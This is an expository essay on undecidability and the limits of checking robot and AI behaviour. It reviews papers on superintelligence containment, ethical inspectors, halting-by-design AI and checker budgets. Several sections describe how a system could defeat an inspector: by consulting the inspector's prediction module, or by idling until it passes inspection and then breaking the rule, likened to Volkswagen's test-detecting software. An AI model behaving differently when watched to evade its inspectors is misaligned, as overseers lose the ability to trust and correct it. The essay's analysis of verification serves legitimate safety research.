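Antihydra is one of many undecided six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page that the same community maintains, listed 608 on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Contributors had run each of them for at least $10^{13}$ steps.

AI systems now help to analyse these machines, but a better description of a machine does not always show whether it will halt. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) that researchers from Google DeepMind and Cambridge used a system built on the Gemini model to study 11 previously undocumented six-state machines. The system found rules that cover many steps at once and proved them in Lean, another proof assistant.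 Nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

Larger machines can encode famous problems. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with the AI model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians then checked every step with several Lean proof checkers. If the proof is correct, the 744-state machine runs forever. A machine's behaviour may therefore be unknown only until someone solves the problem it encodes.

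Like the hospital robot that searches for a proof of $0 = 1$, a machine can list all proofs from the standard axioms of set theory and halt if it finds a contradiction. If those axioms are sound, they are not enough to prove either that this machine halts or that it runs forever. The smallest known machine of this kind has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, so its rule table has at most 430 entries. The first explicit example, in 2016, had 7,910 states. The record stood at 432 from August 2025 until 11 October 2026, then fell four times in eleven days to 215. People used AI systems to find or formalise the last three record-setting machines.

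The smallest possible number is between 6 and 215. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20. As with the robot, stronger axioms may settle the behaviour of any one of these machines.

### Rules for granting access

Computability limits also affect the rules of ordinary computer systems. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its rules for sharing permissions could ever allow a visitor's account to unlock the medicine drawer. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied such questions with a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something it might act on, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that thing.

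Commands change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a list of basic operations, each of which adds or removes a right or creates or deletes a user or an object. A nurse's command might test whether she owns the drawer's record and, if she does, give a colleague the right to unlock the drawer. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a given right.

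Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this for every table and every set of commands. Their proof uses the table as the tape of a Turing machine. Each user represents one cell of the tape, and the rights a user has over itself record the symbol in that cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. Another right links each user to the next. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command, and when the head moves past the last user, a command creates a new one. The right to unlock the drawer represents the halting state, so it leaks exactly when the machine halts.

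The question becomes decidable if each command may perform only one basic operation. Commands can test for the presence of a right but not for its absence, so removing rights never helps cause a leak. Creating many users doesn't help because a command that creates a user can't also link that user to another. One new user can therefore serve in place of all the others. The shortest leak then consists of adding rights one at a time to a table of limited size. An algorithm can search all such sequences, although the search may take a very long time.

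Many systems use a single command to create a file and make its creator the owner, which this restriction rules out because it takes two operations. The general result concerns a checker that must handle any set of commands, so a particular hospital may still be able to check its own permissions.

### A robot that kept changing its mind

A robot can behave erratically even when no question it faces is undecidable. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu gave a small wheeled robot a rule based on Asimov's First Law. Other robots stood in for humans, and if one headed for a hole, the first robot was to get in its way. About twice a second, the first robot simulated its possible next moves, predicted where each would leave it and the others, and chose the best.

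The rescuer coped well when only one robot was in danger. In 33 further runs, two robots headed for the hole at the same time. The rescuer saved neither in 14 of these runs (42 per cent), both in a few, and only one in the rest.

The failures occurred because the rescuer made each decision afresh from the latest sensed positions. When both robots were in almost equally urgent danger, a small change in the readings could make the rescuer turn away from one towards the other, and it sometimes kept switching until it was too late to reach either.

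Each internal simulation looked only a short, fixed time ahead, so it always finished, and the halting problem had no bearing on the result. A designer could reduce the dithering by making the rescuer keep to its first choice unless the other danger became clearly more urgent. That might save more robots, but it would not guarantee a rescue, since the rescuer may be too far away to reach any of them in time.

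### How common are hard cases?

The hard cases so far are machines that people built to defy prediction or found in enormous searches. To see how often ordinary programs are hard to predict, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs could copy, compare and change numbers in three registers, jump to other instructions, publish values, or perform a forbidden action. He ran each program for a limited number of steps and approved it if it had not performed the forbidden action by then.

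To measure the errors, he needed to know which programs were really safe. He counted a program as safe only if he had conclusive evidence, such as that it halted, returned to an earlier configuration, or contained no forbidden instruction. Running for a long time was not enough. He excluded programs he could not classify from the error counts.

Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden action early. Half had done so within two to six steps, depending on program length. The table gives the share of unsafe programs that the test wrongly approved among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions.

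| Steps tested | Unsafe programs wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

At 64 steps the test missed two programs in the whole collection, and at 128 steps or more it missed none. The eight-step test made no errors on programs of four instructions, so longer programs need longer tests.

By contrast, the confidentiality test wrongly rejected some compliant programs no matter how long it ran. The share ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 per cent, depending on the length of the programs. At 4,096 steps it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs, all of which published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at a speed that depended on the secret. One run had therefore always published more than the other when the test stopped, and the test counted the difference as a leak.

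Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it arises mainly when someone writes a program to defeat the checker. His results support this for short random programs, but his error rates exclude the programs he could not settle, which are likely to include the hardest cases. Random programs also differ from the code that engineers write, which may run for months and wait for rare events.

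The Busy Beaver results provide a check without that exclusion, because the five-state proof settles every five-state machine. Only 13 of more than 181 million needed individual treatment. For six states, Blanchard and colleagues put the number of machines to examine at about 33 billion. Counting equivalent machines separately, 1,303 remain undecided, or about one in 25 million. Hard cases are rare here too, but that does not help a gatekeeper whose programs come from someone looking for them.

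### Does autonomy make a robot unpredictable?

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) makes the stronger claim that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. Azadi defines a system as autonomous if it has internal states that its immediate inputs do not fully determine, its own internal logic contributes to its actions, and it can read from and write to its environment.

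In the proof, the system simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. The system's internal states represent the machine's states, and the environment serves as the tape. A question such as "will the system ever reach this state?" then becomes the halting problem.

This does not follow from the three conditions, which do not require an environment large enough to serve as an unlimited tape or internal logic capable of running the universal machine. The proof shows at most that a system with undecidable behaviour could be built to meet the conditions, but the theorem is about every system that meets them. Azadi adds in places that the system can achieve "arbitrary goals". If those include carrying out any computation, Azadi is assuming the computational power that the theorem was supposed to derive from autonomy.

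Langton's ant seems to meet all three conditions, because its heading is an internal state that depends on its history and helps to determine each move, and the ant reads and repaints its surroundings. Suppose it moves on a board of three by three squares whose edges join up, so that an ant leaving on one side returns on the other. There are $2^9$ ways to colour the board, nine positions and four headings, which makes 18,432 configurations. Within that many steps the ant must repeat a configuration, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever. Following it until the first repeat therefore shows whether it will ever reach a given configuration. The ant has the same rules as before and is no less autonomous by Azadi's definition, but nothing about its future is undecidable.

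Azadi could reply that the ant does not produce the "novel behaviors" he expects of an autonomous system, but he would then need to define novelty without building undecidability into it. His argument shows only that if a system can carry out any computation and has unlimited memory, some questions about its future are undecidable. That already followed from Turing's work, and it holds whether or not the system is autonomous.

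Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which real systems lack. He also holds that AI systems cannot have genuine autonomy, and he recommends external controls and rigorous verification for them. So even on his account, the theorem gives no reason to think that a robot's obedience is impossible to verify.

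## Can a robot, or its inspector, work out whether an action breaks the rules?

Several researchers have applied the halting problem to robots. Their theorems concern either a robot that must choose what to do or an inspector who has the robot's program and must judge it. Each theorem assumes a model of the robot, and most of the disagreement is about how much the model leaves out.

### A choice that no robot can always get right

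Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, start from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of children unless someone switches it to another track, where it will hit some workmen. This problem may have no right answer, so they change it step by step until it has one. In an intermediate version, a bystander who doesn't know that rust has jammed the switch shoots a villain who is pulling the lever. The bystander goes wrong only through lack of information.

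In the final version, everyone has all the relevant information. A railway is about to install an automatic controller for the switch, programmed by the same villain, an engineer who says she has reformed. On a certain date, or after a certain sequence of signals, her program might send a trolley onto a track where people are working. She hands over the complete source code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the program can ever do this, and must eventually release her if it cannot. The code determines which choice is right, but no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might have written.

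That much follows from the reduction already used for the medicine drawer. Englert and colleagues then make the guard's task look easier. The engineer promises that her program always finishes quickly, in a time proportional to the length of its input, so no run can go on forever. The guard still cannot always decide. For any Turing machine $M$ and input $w$, she could have written this controller:

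> Count the signals received. Simulate $M$ on $w$ for that many steps. If $M$ stops within them, send the trolley onto the closed track. Otherwise leave the switch alone.

Given 500 signals, the controller simulates 500 steps and finishes. The guard can test any particular list of signals by running the controller on it. But the list can have any length. Some list endangers the workers if $M$ stops on $w$, and no list does otherwise. A guard who could always tell whether such a controller is safe could therefore solve the halting problem. The difficulty comes from the unlimited number of possible lists, even though every run finishes.

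As with the drawer rule, testing can expose a violation but never confirm compliance. A guard who keeps trying longer lists will therefore never release an honest engineer, even with no deadline.

Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. They admit that their cases may be rare and contrived, but point out that "rare" is hard to define here, because the share of programs that are hard to judge depends on how one writes programs down. The controller above looks odd because a railway switch has no need to simulate an unrelated machine, and a sensible guard would be suspicious of one that did.

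Their practical advice uses this by asking producers to supply a specification, the software and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. In the story, this moves the hard work from the guard to the engineer. The guard only has to check the engineer's proof, which always takes a finite time. If the engineer cannot prove her program correct, she can write a simpler one.

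Englert and colleagues are mainly concerned with autonomous weapons, and they fear that governments will misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime by one of their machines as a provably unavoidable exception. The theorem would not support that excuse. It shows that every decision algorithm fails on some program, but a particular failure may have been easy to avoid.

### Deciding whether a program will do harm

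In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) ask whether anyone could safely confine a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They divide the task between two functions. $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ determines whether a program $R$ will harm humans, given the state of the world $D$ as input. $\text{Control}(R, D)$ blocks the program if it will and otherwise lets it run.

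They prove that no algorithm computes $\text{Harm}$ for every program and input, using the medicine-drawer reduction with "harm humans" in place of "unlock the drawer". From this they conclude that containment is impossible, but that depends on two further assumptions.

One is built into the definition of $\text{Control}$, which must be both sound (it blocks every harmful program) and complete (it lets every harmless one run). The theorem does not cover a controller that sometimes blocks harmless programs. The crudest such controller blocks everything, and Alfonseca and colleagues discuss something close to it, a machine sealed off from the world. They object that people would then lose the machine's benefits. So the theorem rules out containment that never blocks anything harmless, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title.

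The other assumption, which extends their argument from arbitrary programs to the superintelligence itself, is that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. However, a machine that can simulate a program need not act on the result. They quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, but such a man can work through a program without carrying out any harm it specifies. To show that a question about one fixed machine is undecidable, they need the machine to carry out whatever program it receives, including the harmful part. Some machines may come close to that, but it is a design choice and does not follow from intelligence.

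Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that designers can use only programs they can verify. They agree that this works for tasks such as train scheduling, but they do not think it can work for a superintelligence, which would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is an engineering judgement that the theorem does not establish.

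Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people manage without absolute guarantees. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events that launches missiles, yet people reasonably use their phones every day. The researchers doubt that this "practical safety" extends to superintelligence, and write that a checker will at best have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. But if the checker may refuse any program it cannot verify as safe, all of its errors can be refusals of harmless programs.

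### A robot that acts only on proof

Manuel Alfonseca, the paper's first author, goes further than the paper. He holds that Asimov's First Law is equivalent to the halting problem, and that therefore no advance in technology will make it possible to implement the law in a robot.

Before each action, a cautious version of the hospital robot spends up to one second searching for a proof, from fixed axioms about the hospital, that the action will injure nobody. It acts only if it finds a proof, and otherwise stays where it is. The search always ends, so the robot never has to solve the halting problem. If the axioms are true and a stationary robot injures nobody, this robot never injures anyone.

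The cautious robot will refuse many harmless actions, but refusing to act does not break a prohibition. It therefore obeys the half of the First Law that forbids injuring people, even though no algorithm can tell for every action whether it is harmful. Alfonseca's conclusion does not hold for that half.

How useful such a robot would be depends on what counts as harmless. Almost any action could lead to harm. The philosopher Derek Leben has warned that a robot with no threshold for likely harm would be unable to do even the most basic tasks. The designers would have to write an acceptable level of risk into the rule, and the proof would show only that the robot stays within that level.

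Staying still is no longer a safe default under the other half of the First Law, which forbids letting people come to harm through inaction. Suppose, in the railway example, that unjust imprisonment counts as harm. A guard that releases the engineer only after finding a proof that her controller is harmless never endangers the workers, but it leaves some honest engineers in custody forever and so harms them through inaction. A guard that releases everyone endangers the workers. To always avoid both kinds of harm, a guard would have to decide correctly whether each possible controller is harmless, which no algorithm can do.

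This argument requires the guard's decision to be final. If the guard could block the switch at the moment the controller tried to misdirect a trolley, the guard could release the engineer at once without having to predict anything.

Inaction can also be the worst choice when nothing is undecidable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, describes an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren. It has less than a second to choose between driving off a 400-metre cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. If the program is still deliberating when time runs out, the bus goes off the cliff, so a robot that waited for proof would choose the cliff by default.

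Alfonseca is right about the complete First Law, provided that the law demands the correct choice in every possible situation, including those that depend on an arbitrary program. The argument would not apply to a weaker law. In Asimov's 1957 novel *The Naked Sun*, a detective restates the First Law so that it covers only harm the robot knows about. The cautious guard can obey that version because it does not know that the engineer is innocent. The weaker law also protects people less, since a robot could comply by knowing very little.

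### An inspector with full access

A robot that chooses its own actions can fall back on caution, but an inspector has to give a verdict on someone else's robot. In a study of such inspectors, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, model a robot as a program that repeats a cycle of three stages:

- **Sense:** the robot updates its information about itself, its surroundings and the robots near it.
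- **Plan:** it works out which actions are possible and chooses among them.
- **Act:** it carries out the chosen action, which may be a movement or a message to another robot.

Every cycle ends in finite time, so the robot never freezes in the middle of a decision. The programs are deterministic, and the proofs do not assume that the robots learn. The inspector can read a robot's program and watch its behaviour. When two robots interact, the inspector can also see all their internal data.

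The result for robots with unlimited memory adapts the medicine-drawer reduction to this cycle. The robot simulates a hundred steps of a Turing machine in each cycle and switches from obedient to forbidden actions if that machine halts. The robot needs unlimited memory because the simulated machine may use more and more tape.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also wanted a result for robots with limited memory, so they devised an argument that does not use the halting problem. It concerns a message from one robot to another. Suppose two hospital robots meet at a lift that a patient urgently needs. The robot standing back can tell the one at the door either "wait" or "go ahead", and the rule allows only "wait". Suppose also that the inspector has a module that always gives a correct yes-or-no prediction of whether the sender's message will comply, based on both robots' programs and the receiver's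 state and situation.

The model includes a list of exceptional situations in which a message may depend only on the receiver's program, state and situation. Assume that the meeting at the lift is on the list. The module then needs no information about the sender except its program. Now install the following instructions in both robots:

1. Read the other robot's program, state and situation.
2. Ask the inspector's module whether a robot with that program would comply if it sent a message to the other robot now.
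3. If the module answers yes, send "go ahead". If it answers no, send "wait".

Both robots run the same program, so the module's answer at step 2 predicts whether the sender is about to choose the compliant message or the forbidden one. The sender then sends whichever message the module did not predict. The module is therefore wrong in either case, so no such module exists.

The robot defeats the inspector at step 2 by consulting the inspector's own module before it chooses. The contradiction arises only if the robot can get the module's answers, either from the module itself or by running a copy of it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann state that no deterministic module can succeed, "algorithmic or otherwise", which sounds stronger than Turing's theorem about algorithms. However, the argument does not apply to a module whose answers the robot cannot get.

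This matters most for robots with limited memory. The theorem for that case rules out only "feasible" modules, meaning ones small and fast enough for a robot to use. An inspector with a far larger computer than the robot's might be able to predict everything the robot does. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also state the result for robots without memory limits. That version drops the requirement that the module be feasible, but it still requires robots that can consult the module.

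They conclude that inspectors cannot rely on an "ethical governor", a component meant to keep a robot's behaviour ethical. This does not follow for a governor that checks the message after the robot has chosen it. At the lift, such a governor would only have to let "wait" through and block "go ahead", and the robot would have no further chance to do the opposite. The module in the theorem has to predict the choice, which is harder. The proof already assumes that the inspector can tell a permitted message from a forbidden one.

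One of the two remedies Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest is to avoid "non-trivial" rules by writing laws that leave no room for differing opinions, such as a law that a vehicle must always put its passengers' survival first. This does not help under their own definition, which counts a rule as non-trivial if, in some listed situation, one possible message complies with it and another breaks it. A clear rule still meets that definition, because a robot can send the wrong message.

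The other remedy, limiting the programs that designers may use, does work. For example, an inspector could accept only robots whose messages come from a short table, and check every entry. The theorem applies to an inspector who must judge any program that fits the model, including one written to make his verdict wrong, but a hospital doesn't have to give its inspector that task.

### Robots that never finish

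In a later paper, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, look for a counterpart of Rice's theorem for robots. To allow for robots that never return a final answer, they describe a robot's behaviour as an endless stream of interactions,

$$(s_0, b_0),\ (s_1, b_1),\ (s_2, b_2),\ \ldots$$

where $s_i$ is what the robot senses in cycle $i$ and $b_i$ is what it does in response. A rule is a set of permitted streams. A robot obeys the rule if every stream it can produce belongs to that set.

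Their theorem applies to rules that they call regular. A regular rule meets two conditions:

- If a stream breaks the rule, it still does so when any finite period of idling comes before it.
- If a stream of nothing but idling breaks the rule, it still does so when any finite period of activity comes before it.

For every regular rule that some robots keep and others break, no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether it obeys.

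The two conditions match the two cases of the proof. If an idle robot obeys the rule, the proof uses a robot that idles while it simulates a Turing machine $M$ and starts misbehaving if $M$ stops. If an idle robot breaks the rule, the proof uses a robot that works properly during the simulation and goes idle if $M$ stops. In both cases, the robot obeys the rule exactly when $M$ never stops. The conditions ensure that what the robot does after the simulation breaks the rule, despite what it did during the simulation.

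The rule about the medicine drawer is regular, because unlocking the drawer without a badge breaks it even after a period of idling. The rule that the robot must eventually deliver every dose is also regular, because leaving a request unanswered forever breaks it, whatever the robot did earlier. A rule that the robot must not move during its first ten cycles is not regular, because moving in cycle three breaks it but the same movement after ten idle cycles does not. An inspector can check this rule completely, because the model limits the computation in each cycle and allows only finitely many sensor signals, which leaves finitely many ten-cycle histories to try. The theorem would therefore be false without the regularity condition.

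The proof also needs a robot that can carry out any computation. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen allow a robot with a weaker processor to hand the simulation to an outside computer, which reports back if $M$ stops. The proof still requires unlimited memory, but in the outside computer rather than in the robot.

They then let the inspector not only read the program but also connect to the robot, choose what it senses and watch its responses for any finite time before giving a verdict. The robot can follow the inspection's progress. They prove that no such inspector is always right about a regular, non-trivial rule, again whether or not the inspector uses an algorithm.

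If idling obeys the rule, a simple robot can defeat the inspector. It idles until it learns the verdict, then breaks the rule if it passed and keeps idling if it failed, so the inspector is wrong either way. This time the robot needs to know only the verdict, not how the inspector reached it. Keeping the verdict secret might not help, since a robot that finds itself working on a ward can infer that it passed.

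Wrongly approving the robot is the more serious error, because patients may be hurt, whereas a wrong rejection only deprives the hospital of a machine that would have done nothing. An inspector who rejects every robot whose conduct might depend on the outcome of an inspection makes only the less serious error. The precaution is realistic, since in 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them.

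Based on their theorems, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen recommend "correctness-by-construction", which means developing a program so that its correctness follows from how it is built, instead of trying to establish it afterwards.

### Rules about how a machine works

Fox objects that researchers have applied Rice's theorem too broadly. Alfonseca and colleagues, for instance, also use it to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, every machine that computes the same function has it too. Otherwise it is syntactic. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits.

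Many traits that people want in a machine may be syntactic. Fox describes a machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it and then returns a harmless answer. It computes the same function as a machine that never wrote the secret, but anyone watching the tape could have read it. Meeting a time limit is also a syntactic trait, because every program has a slower version that gives the same answers. Fox conjectures that both intelligence and morality involve a time limit. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent, and the bus that deliberates too long does not act morally. If the conjecture is right, Rice's theorem leaves open whether an algorithm can recognise intelligent or moral machines.

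Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not cover syntactic traits, but they may be undecidable for other reasons. Fox proves that some of them are, and accepts that containment is also undecidable if it depends only on a machine's outputs. The main theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues relies directly on the halting problem, not on Rice's theorem.

The same direct approach works for Fox's examples. If the simulation itself leaks nothing, the corridor display that shows a secret only if $M$ stops is contained exactly when $M$ never stops. So the question remains undecidable even if we forbid leaks during the computation.

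The railway controller always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input, and it is harmless exactly when $M$ never stops. So for many time limits, even if "moral" means "always answers within the limit and never chooses a harmful action", no algorithm can recognise every moral machine. A condition on a program's inner workings helps an inspector only if it is strict enough to rule out programs like the controller. One such condition is a ban on any instruction that unlocks the medicine drawer.

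### A First Law for a planner

Long before these theorems appeared, the American computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to build a limited version of the First Law into a program. Their 1994 paper *The First Law of Robotics* dealt with software agents, which act on computer systems instead of the physical world. An agent told to free disk space, for example, might delete files that its user could never replace.

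Weld and Etzioni worked with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Someone must first list what each available action requires and what it changes. Weld and Etzioni let users add "dont-disturb" conditions, such as a ban on deleting files that have no copy on tape. The planner compares the listed effects of each action it considers with these conditions. If an effect could violate one, the planner must add a step to prevent that, such as copying the file first, or find another plan. Users could also add "restore" conditions, which require the agent to put certain things back as they were once it has finished.

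This planner assembles plans from known actions and can check each of them against the conditions by a finite comparison, so it never has to analyze an arbitrary program. Like the cautious robot, it may fail to find a safe plan even when one exists, but if the descriptions are accurate, the plans it does produce violate none of the conditions.

Weld and Etzioni kept the task manageable by leaving out most of the duty to prevent harm. Their agent must not cause new violations but need not correct existing ones, so it may leave a private file open if anyone could already read it. They also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that every action has exactly the listed effects, and that nothing else changes the world. None of these assumptions would hold for long on a hospital ward, where patients and staff move about and sensors give wrong readings.

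## Does it help that real robots are finite and can be made to stop?

Almost all of the undecidability proofs so far give the robot, or a computer that it uses, unlimited memory. No real machine has that, so those proofs don't directly apply to real robots. A single algorithm can determine, for every robot with a fixed amount of memory, whether it will ever break the drawer rule and whether it will deliver every dose that nurses request, but the algorithm can take too long to be practical.

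### Why a finite machine must repeat itself

A bit of memory has two possible values, so $m$ bits have $2^m$ combinations. Suppose these bits hold everything inside the robot that affects its next step, including its place in the program. Then the robot has at most $2^m$ possible states.

A closed robot receives nothing from outside. If it is deterministic and has $m$ bits of memory, it must return to an earlier state within $2^m$ steps and then repeat the same cycle, as Langton's ant does on a small board. An inspector who runs the robot for $2^m$ steps has therefore seen everything it will ever do.

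A delivery robot is not closed, because nurses, doors and lifts keep sending it signals, and the sequence of signals may never repeat. But its sensors can deliver only finitely many different signals at each step, so the inspector can draw a map with a point for every state and an arrow for every signal that might arrive in that state. The robot obeys the drawer rule if no path of arrows from the starting point leads to a wrongful unlocking. A search that visits each point once will find such a path or show that none exists. For the delivery rule, the inspector looks for a loop that the robot could repeat forever while a request is waiting.

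Pérez-Acle analysed very small models this way. Of the 2,744 possible models with three states, 1,850 satisfy his safety rule and only 392 satisfy his response rule. He also tried a cruder safety test, which a model passes only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. No unsafe model passed, but the share of safe models that passed fell from 71.9 per cent at three states to 47.3 per cent at five.

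The count must include any outside storage the robot can use. If the robot can send notes to a hospital server, the server's memory belongs in $m$ too.

Limiting a program's length does not have the same effect as limiting its memory. There are only finitely many programs of up to a thousand characters, so a correct table of the safe ones exists. But Pérez-Acle points out that no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit. If one could, we could check whether any program is safe by looking it up in the table for its length, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Short programs can still be hard to judge because they may use unlimited memory.

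### The arithmetic for 300 bits

Suppose a robot has only 300 bits of memory, less than it takes to store 40 letters of ordinary text. The number of possible states is

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}.$$

A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would need about $2 \times 10^{72}$ seconds, or $6 \times 10^{64}$ years, to go through them all. The universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old. The computer also couldn't keep a list of the states it had visited, because even at one bit per state, each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe would have to store 20 billion bits. Each extra bit of memory doubles the work, and real robots have billions of bits.

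These figures rule out checking the states one at a time, but an inspector may not need to. Suppose 299 of the robot's bits form a clock that counts seconds, and the last bit records whether a badge is in the reader. If the only unlock instruction runs only when the badge bit is set, a two-line argument shows that the robot never unlocks the drawer without a badge in any of the $2^{300}$ states. Suppose a programmer then adds an instruction to unlock the drawer when the clock reaches its highest value. No test would run long enough to reach the violation, but anyone reading the program would notice it immediately. Practical verification methods depend on arguments that cover many states at once.

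### Building machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose designing AI systems so that they can be checked. They accept that no algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary AI system, whether all its outputs will be acceptable. They would therefore build systems from parts with proven properties and require every system to halt. They assume that a "judge function" already exists, which is a program that takes an input and an output and reports whether the output is acceptable. For the hospital robot, the input might be a sensor reading and the output a command to the lock.

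Their simplest example is a feed-forward neural network, which passes its input through a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple functions. It has no loops, so it always finishes. If the input has $L$ bits, an inspector can run the network on all $2^L$ possible inputs and apply the judge function to each result. Melo and colleagues call the question decidable but intractable. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 15 pixels has 300 bits, so the inspector would face the same $2^{300}$ cases as before.

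They also suggest a method that takes much less computation: run the judge function on each output before it is sent, and send a harmless substitute if the judge function rejects it. This requires no prediction and works whenever the system and the judge function both always finish. But every input must have an acceptable substitute output, and Fox's school bus, which could only choose whom to endanger, may not have one. The judge function must also work from one input and one output, which is impossible for a rule that every dose must eventually arrive.

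Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and it could go on forever if it never produced the token that marks the end, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly adds an outer loop, which may have no limit. Melo and colleagues would put a step counter on the whole system, or build in a parameter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They want limits nearer to $2^{80}$ than to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, the number of states of a one-million-bit memory. The computer in the 300-bit example could go through $2^{80}$ cases in two weeks.

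Another of their suggestions is to give the system a reason to stop. They define its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, as

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. They write that this mathematically guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system really maximises $U$ and can stop itself. Their paper begins from the concern that a trained system may pursue something other than the objective its designers specified. A counter that cuts the power does not depend on what the system pursues.

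Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts may still behave badly, but they claim that guaranteed halting makes it possible to decide whether it will behave badly.

### When halting is not enough

That claim holds if the system has finitely many possible inputs, because an inspector can run it to the end on each one. It fails if the inputs are unlimited, as the villain's railway controller showed. Pérez-Acle reduces the same counterexample to one line. For a Turing machine $M$ and input $w$, his program $q$ takes any whole number $n$ and returns

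$$q(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M \text{ stops on } w \text{ within } n \text{ steps} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose output 1 unlocks the drawer without a badge. Like the controller, $q$ stops on every input, but it obeys the drawer rule exactly when $M$ never stops on $w$.

Melo and colleagues' step counter avoids this counterexample because it sets one limit, say $T$ steps, for all inputs, which is a stronger guarantee than halting alone. A program that must stop within $T$ steps can read at most $T$ symbols, so the rest of a longer input cannot affect it and the inspector has only finitely many cases to check. The running time of $q$ grows with $n$, so no single limit covers all its runs.

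The counter must also cover the robot's whole working life. Suppose the hospital shuts its robot down every night and restarts it every morning with the previous day's notes. Each day's run halts, but if the notes can grow without limit, the days together form one endless computation. The robot can simulate one more step of $M$ each day and unlock the drawer once $M$ stops. If the notes have a fixed maximum size, the robot has finite memory, and the drawer rule is decidable whether or not the robot ever halts.

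### Can a checker be faster than the program it checks?

Suppose the hospital stops every program after $T$ steps, and an inspector wants to know whether a program will break the drawer rule before then. The inspector can find out by running the program in a simulator for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows that an inspector who must be right about every program cannot save much time in the worst case by reading the code instead.

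For any checker that always finishes, he constructs a program $d_T$ with these instructions:

> Run the checker on this program with the limit $T$. If the checker approves, unlock the drawer without a badge. If it rejects, do nothing.

If the checker approves $d_T$ quickly, $d_T$ unlocks the drawer before the limit, so the approval was wrong. If the checker rejects it quickly, $d_T$ never unlocks the drawer, so the rejection was wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore take so long to check $d_T$ that the program has no time left to act on the result. On a standard model of a computer, the checker needs at least $T/c$ steps for large $T$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the checker and on how efficiently one program can run another.

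The program $d_T$ is short, because the only part that grows with the limit is the number $T$. An hour at a million steps a second is 3.6 billion steps, which takes only 32 bits to write down. Each bit added to $T$ can double the time the checker needs.

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for half the limit. At a limit of 1,024, it gave its verdict after 513 steps, and the program unlocked the safe at step 515. Six other quick checkers, including one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were also wrong at every limit. The eighth checker simulated the program for the whole limit and was always right. Its approval came one step too late for the program to use, so the program committed no violation within the limit. It would have committed one soon afterwards, so the approval is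 useful only if the hospital stops the program at step $T$.

A checker that is faster on every program must therefore sometimes make a mistake or give no answer. The hospital could instead run each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action if the program attempts it. In the worst case, this takes about as long as an always-correct check. The theorem does not settle average running times, and short tests caught nearly all the unsafe programs in Pérez-Acle's random sample.

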